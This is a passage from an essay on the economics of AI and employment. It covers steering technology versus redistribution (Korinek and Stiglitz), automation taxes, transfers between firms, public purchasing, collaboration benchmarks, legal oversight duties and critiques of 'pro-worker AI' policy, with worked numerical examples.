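Clients give companies a better reason to keep skilled people. Banerjee and Wang cite a field experiment by Yang and colleagues in which clients relied more on a service, and got more value from it, when a human specialist worked alongside the AI. A law firm that can charge more for a lawyer's involvement, for example, doesn't need a subsidy to keep its lawyers. Banerjee and Wang also cite Tambe's finding that investments in AI created the most value in companies where expertise in the business was widely spread among staff.

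That advantage may last much longer if clients are paying for someone who knows their circumstances and will take responsibility for the advice than if they are paying for a more accurate answer. Better AI will reduce the premium for accuracy, and the example of the service firms suggests that even a small reduction could change a whole region.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb question whether an incentive to automate is bad for workers. In *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023), a reply to arguments like Brynjolfsson's, they point out that automating one person's scarce skill can open a job to many others, as navigation software did for taxi driving. They think a policy that held back such tools could protect well-paid specialists but harm people with less training.

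They are right that the losses of existing workers do not show that there is too much automation. But recent employment data fit poorly with the more hopeful half of their argument. If AI were mainly opening skilled work to people with little experience, we would expect young workers to be among the first to benefit, yet in the United States they have lost ground in the occupations most exposed to AI. The people who gain could still be older workers who move in from other fields, or customers who pay lower prices.

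Some buyers already pay for interpretability because they have to justify their decisions. American lenders, for example, must be able to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, and readable scorecards like those Bruce Hoadley designed at Fair Isaac make those reasons easy to find. A developer that wants to sell to banks therefore has an incentive to build models that their staff can explain.

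This demand for explanations comes partly from the law, so it is weak evidence of what an unregulated market would supply. It may also be too easy to satisfy, since a bank can attach post hoc explanations to an opaque model and applicants have no practical way to check whether those explanations reflect how the model made its decision.

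## How policy could change the incentives

Moving money from the winners of automation to the losers is expensive, and large transfers are hard to sustain politically. If transfers cost nothing, a government could let companies choose the most productive technology and compensate the losers afterwards. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) examines when a government should influence the technology itself instead.

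### Steering or redistributing

The two economists compare a competitive market with a planner who can choose the economy's technology, A, but can't redistribute income. People earn money from the labour and capital they supply, and the technology determines how much each kind of labour and capital earns. The planner maximises:

welfare = sum over all people of (weight on the person × satisfaction from the income they earn under A)

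Companies choose whichever technology produces the most. Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) illustrate the difference with a model of automation, in which A is the share of tasks that machines do, K is capital and L is labour:

output = (K/A)^A × (L/(1 − A))^(1 − A)

Owners of capital receive a share A of the output and workers receive the rest. With 60 units of capital and 40 of labour, the results are:

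| Tasks that machines do | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (the market's choice) | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 55% | 99.5 | 44.8 | 54.7 |
| 50% | 98 | 49 | 49 |

Holding automation to 55 per cent raises workers' income by 12 per cent and reduces output by only half a per cent, because output barely changes near its peak. A planner who cares equally about both groups and values a 1 per cent rise in income equally for either would choose about that level.

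If transfers wasted nothing, the same planner would automate 60 per cent of tasks and split the 100 units evenly, which is better for workers than steering. But if half of every transfer were wasted, taking one unit from owners would cost them 1.7 per cent of their income and raise workers' income by only 1.25 per cent, so the planner would rely on steering. Korinek and Stiglitz find that, in general, steering is worth more when the safety net is less efficient.

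Their theory also suggests which innovations to favour. An innovation is better for workers if it complements their labour, if the workers it helps are relatively poor, and if labour accounts for a large share of producing the goods. An earlier version, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), adds two criteria: how much more of the product people buy when its price falls, and whether poorer people buy it, since progress on goods they buy raises their real income.

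These criteria avoid some of the problems with the term "pro-worker". Korinek and Stiglitz count Google Maps as good for workers because it let millions of people earn money as drivers. Their planner can weigh those gains against the losses of a smaller number of experienced drivers.

When capital and labour are poor substitutes, which the 2021 paper treats as the more realistic case, a planner who wants higher wages should make capital, rather than labour, more productive, because this makes labour scarcer relative to capital. A label such as "labour-augmenting" is therefore a poor guide to what a government should support.

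The benefit of steering also depends on how far AI has already reduced the value of labour. At first, steering becomes more worthwhile as wages fall, because extra pay helps poorer workers more. Beyond a critical threshold, it becomes less worthwhile, because there is little pay left to raise. A policy that lifts wages by 10 per cent gives $4,000 to someone who earns $40,000, but only $400 to someone who earns $4,000. Past the threshold, the best policy shifts towards redistribution, and any remaining steering should aim more at people's well-being than at their productivity.

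The theory does not give a date or wage for the threshold. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek recommends steering AI now while preparing other ways to share income, such as public stakes in AI companies or a universal income that grows with the economy's non-labour income. This seems sensible because AI agents have improved quickly, and a government that waited until wages collapsed would have to build those institutions in a hurry.

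### Taxes and transfers between companies

Taxing labour and software equally would correct a distortion that governments created. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the American tax code taxes hiring workers much more heavily than investing in algorithms that automate their work. Suppose a job costs $50,000 before tax if a person does it and $55,000 if software does it. With a 25 per cent tax on labour and a 5 per cent tax on software, the company would pay $62,500 for the person or $57,750 for the software, so it would choose the software even though it uses more resources.

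Acemoglu and colleagues would equalise the marginal taxes on hiring, training, equipment and software. They say only that this could shift companies' choices. The change would matter most where the two options cost about the same. If the software cost $30,000, the company would buy it under either tax system.

An automation tax goes further, because it deliberately makes automation more expensive than its market price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose one to correct the loss of demand that companies impose on one another when they replace workers. With N companies and a demand loss of ℓ for each automated task, each company already bears ℓ/N, so the tax charges it for the rest:

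tax per automated task = ℓ × (1 − 1/N)

In the earlier example of ten companies, ℓ was 0.35 of a wage, which gives a tax of 31.5 per cent of the wage. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare this tax with five popular alternatives. Applying their formulas to the same ten companies gives:

| Policy | Tasks automated | Level that maximises joint profit | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
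| Universal basic income | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
| Workers receive half of profits | 65.5% | 35% | 30.5 |
| Five of the ten companies agree to hold back | 59.5% on average | 35% | 24.5 |
| Retraining and new jobs replace 90% of lost pay | 69.5% | 65% | 4.5 |
| Automation tax | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A basic income gives every company more customers whether or not it automates, and a tax on profits takes the same proportion either way, so neither changes a company's decision to automate. An agreement among companies to limit automation fails because each does better by breaking it. Retraining nearly closes the gap between how much companies automate and how much automation is desirable, by raising the desirable amount. If displaced workers find good jobs, demand falls only slightly and companies can safely automate most of their tasks.

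The tax doesn't have to be exact. The loss grows with the square of the gap, so a tax at half the ideal rate would recover three quarters of the lost profit. If the government spent the revenue on successful retraining, the required tax would shrink over time.

Automation would be harder to measure than the formula implies. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that a tax authority could demand payroll and purchasing records, but these would not always be enough. For example, it isn't clear that a lawyer who drafts contracts in half the time with AI has automated half a job. The bigger problem is that nobody has yet observed the loss of demand that the tax is meant to correct. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, the same theory would imply subsidizing automation.

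Banerjee and Wang instead propose a transfer from automated firms to firms that keep their teams. It would apply in regions where keeping a team is more profitable than automating only if enough other firms also keep theirs. In the earlier example of such a region, suppose 10 of 100 firms still have full teams, and each earns $70,000 a year less than it would by automating. If the 90 automated firms each paid $7,000, the other ten would each receive $63,000. Together, these amounts would close the $70,000 gap, making the two choices equally profitable.

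Banerjee and Wang would set a larger transfer, equal to the full benefit that a team's spending brings to other firms, so that firms also have a reason to rebuild teams. The transfer needs no public money and ends once every firm has a team. But if too few teams remain, their planner lets automation continue because rebuilding would cost too much. The transfer may also need a credible public commitment to recovery, since firms won't rebuild if they expect their neighbours to keep automating.

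California and China already run similar schemes for cars, in which manufacturers that sell too few electric vehicles buy credits from those that sell more. These precedents make it plausible that governments could administer the transfer. But it is far easier to check whether a car is electric than whether a law firm employs a working team or keeps a few people on just to collect the payment.

### Public purchasing and research

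Governments can also influence technology as customers. In 2023, government insurance programmes paid 43 per cent of the $4.9 trillion the United States spent on health care, and public money covered 92 per cent of spending on schools. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore start with these two sectors, where much of the work depends on trained people's decisions about individual patients and pupils.

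The economists suggest that government agencies set goals for how AI should support staff, buy tools that meet those goals, and adjust what public insurance pays for care by nurse practitioners who use AI. This would give developers customers for products that the rest of the market may neglect. Agencies would need more technical knowledge to do this well, so the economists also propose a federal AI division to advise them.

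The proposal's main evidence comes from two earlier programmes. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties to promote electronic health records, the share of American hospitals using them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade. The E-Rate programme has subsidised internet access for schools and libraries since the 1990s, and by 2021, 95 per cent of public school classrooms had Wi-Fi. Public money can spread a technology quickly, but neither figure measures whether the technology improved the work of doctors or teachers, and improving work is the harder part of the proposal.

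Research grants address a different market failure. A company that discovers how to make people and AI work well together can't easily stop competitors from copying the idea, so it has too little incentive to look for one. The American government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, and Acemoglu and colleagues would direct some of this money to the design of collaborative systems. Such research is needed because many experiments have found that people with AI do worse than the AI alone, but most advanced AI research now happens in companies. Industry hired close to 70 per cent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004.

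The economists would have teams compete for prizes, as DARPA, the American military research agency, does, to avoid protecting weak projects. China's industrial policy also relies on fierce competition, and most of the companies it subsidises eventually fail. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that so many publicly funded failures could be politically acceptable in America.

### Bargaining power, competition and workers' data

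Like Acemoglu and colleagues, Korinek and Stiglitz find that employers may accept a less efficient method to weaken their workers' position. In their model, specialised workers are harder to replace and can demand more pay, so companies choose a less specialised way of working than a planner who cares about workers would. Giving workers a say in which technology the company buys addresses this problem directly.

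Korinek suggests giving works councils and other worker representatives a role in company decisions. Acemoglu and colleagues would also update health and safety rules to limit untested AI and intrusive surveillance. Neither presents evidence that worker representation has changed what AI companies build. Representatives may also protect existing staff at the expense of people who want to join the occupation. This matters because employment has fallen most clearly among young people.

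Partly for that reason, Acemoglu and colleagues also want looser licensing rules, so that a paralegal with AI, for example, could do some of a lawyer's tasks. The American Medical Association has resisted such changes for decades. Looser rules would reduce some workers' bargaining power to give others more opportunity.

Competition policy, such as stricter merger control and action against predatory pricing, could reduce the dominance of a few AI developers and make room for start-ups with other business models. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that more competition among the companies that use AI, such as rival call centres, leads to more automation. This conflicts with the policy less than it may seem to, because a government could break up a dominant developer without increasing the number of call centres. Still, cheaper AI from competing developers would encourage automation, so the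 policy could help or harm workers.

Rights over training data would let workers sell the data their work produces. Few employees would willingly train an apprentice who was going to replace them, as Acemoglu and colleagues put it, yet companies can train AI on their staff's recorded work without asking. The customer support assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied learned from the best workers' conversations, and those workers gained the least from it. If companies can copy experts' skills without paying them, workers have less reason to develop those skills.

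A right to payment could correct that, but it might also slow the spread of the knowledge that helped the newer support workers so much. Dividing the payment would be difficult, since a model learns from thousands of conversations at once. Acemoglu and colleagues compare the present situation to the early years of online music piracy, before the law addressed it, and leave the details of the new rights open.

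### Testing people and AI together

Buyers can't reward AI systems for collaborating well if nobody measures collaboration. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that standard benchmarks push research towards replacing people because they test AI alone. They would keep these benchmarks for quick checks, and add tests with simulated users to help developers compare early designs and tests with real people for systems close to release.

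The first proposed benchmark uses real problems from open-source software projects. Programmers would work alone, at the same time as an AI, or in turns with it. The AI would also work alone. Researchers would record how many problems were solved under each arrangement, how long it took, and whether people accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones. Programmers would also solve new problems without AI before and after the session, to see whether their skills had changed.

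Testing the AI alone would show whether a system gets a high team score by doing all the work while the person watches, and the skill test would detect whether it makes its users more dependent.

Tests with people are slow, expensive and noisy, and the results depend on the participants' skill with AI. Kulveit and colleagues hope that shared platforms will reduce the cost, as they have for LMArena, a public ranking based on ordinary users' votes. Simulated users are cheaper but probably show less bias, fatigue and variety than real ones, so the researchers would still use human participants in the final tests.

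Nobody yet knows whether such a benchmark would change what developers build. Benchmarks have guided AI research before, and methods such as CollabLLM can already train a model to improve the result of a whole conversation. A public test would also help buyers who now see only how accurate a model is on its own. But it would not measure wages or employment, so a system could score well at working with people and still halve the number of workers a company needs.

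### Legal duties to explain and oversee

Better information for buyers doesn't protect people who are not a model's customers, such as loan applicants a bank wrongly refuses. Legal duties give the bank a reason to take these applicants into account.

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, and the rule makes no exception for complicated models. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further. It treats many systems for hiring, managing workers and scoring borrowers as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Employers must assign people with suitable training and authority to oversee them. People can ask for an explanation of the part such a system played in a decision that significantly affects them.

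Under the Act, most of these duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. Even on the original timetable, they would have had only four months to produce results by December 2026.

In Anthropic's test of coding agents, most people approved a clearly dangerous command, so a law that only requires human approval may accomplish little. Regulators could instead make companies responsible for how well their reviewers oversee the AI, by asking them to measure how many errors the reviewers catch. Companies could do this by planting errors, for example, as Yin and colleagues suggest.

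Legal duties to explain decisions have a similar weakness, because applicants can't check the reasons they receive. Auditors with access to the model could check for them by using Madsen and colleagues' test, which changes the factor cited as the reason to see whether the decision changes. Without such tests, the law may create more demand for explanations that sound convincing than for ones that reflect how the model made its decision.

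### Can governments steer well?

Tadepalli accepts policies that change market incentives but objects to policies that try to change AI itself, such as public purchasing, grants and prizes. Because a tool's effect on workers depends on the rest of the economy, nobody can certify in advance that it will be good for them. An agency that funded More Like This, the patent search tool, could not have known how the patent office would use the hours the tool saved.

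This is a strong objection to permanently labeling software, but a public buyer doesn't need such a label. The patent office decides for itself how many examiners to employ, and a hospital can compare two tools and keep the one that helps its nurses take on harder work. The objection applies more to grants and prizes, where the funder chooses a tool long before anyone uses it. Funders could limit the problem by rewarding measured results, such as better decisions and lasting skill, without promising anything about wages.

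Tadepalli also thinks that the incentive policies are redistribution and that calling them a way to get better AI is misleading. Korinek and Stiglitz could agree that they are redistribution. In their theory, steering is a form of redistribution that a government uses when direct transfers are too wasteful. The two sides would then disagree about how efficient taxes and benefits are, which varies by country.

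The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, raises a broader objection. Its *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that planners lack the knowledge to pick winning technologies or foresee their effects. Spreadsheets created careers in financial analysis, and satellite navigation made ride-hailing and delivery apps possible. A government that had tried to protect bookkeepers or map-readers might have prevented those jobs from appearing. The institute would rather the government invest in education, keep markets competitive and strengthen safety nets.

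The history of bank tellers supports the point about foresight, since hardly anyone expected that cash machines would leave tellers in work and phones would displace them. But a tax system that favours software over people also steers technology, without anyone having judged the result. *Distorted Innovation* (2023) takes the middle position that companies are best placed to experiment and carry out innovations, but market incentives can systematically push them in the wrong direction. Taxing software and labour equally fits that position better than offering a prize for a particular kind of teaching software, because equal taxes leave companies to decide which tools to build.

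The institute also asks what market failure a government would be correcting, and the answer differs between proposals. The tax bias is documented, and Acemoglu and Restrepo have evidence that companies target highly paid tasks. The loss of demand that would justify an automation tax is so far only a theory. A government guided by this question would therefore start by changing taxes on labour and leave the automation tax until the data support it.

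Others think the debate overstates technology's role. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), by Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer, attributes slow wage growth in the United States to policy decisions that gave employers too much power. It argues that wages suffered as unions declined and the federal minimum wage lost value, and that technology had little to do with it. If so, the best AI policy would be to strengthen workers' bargaining position, whatever kind of AI companies build.

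However, higher pay without any influence over technology can encourage the automation that workers fear. If a union raises a technician's pay from $35 to $40 an hour, a machine that does the same work for $37 an hour becomes worth buying. A union can protect its members better if it also negotiates over which tools the company buys and how it uses them. This still does little for young people whom the company never hires, who would still depend on training, public employment or a better safety net.
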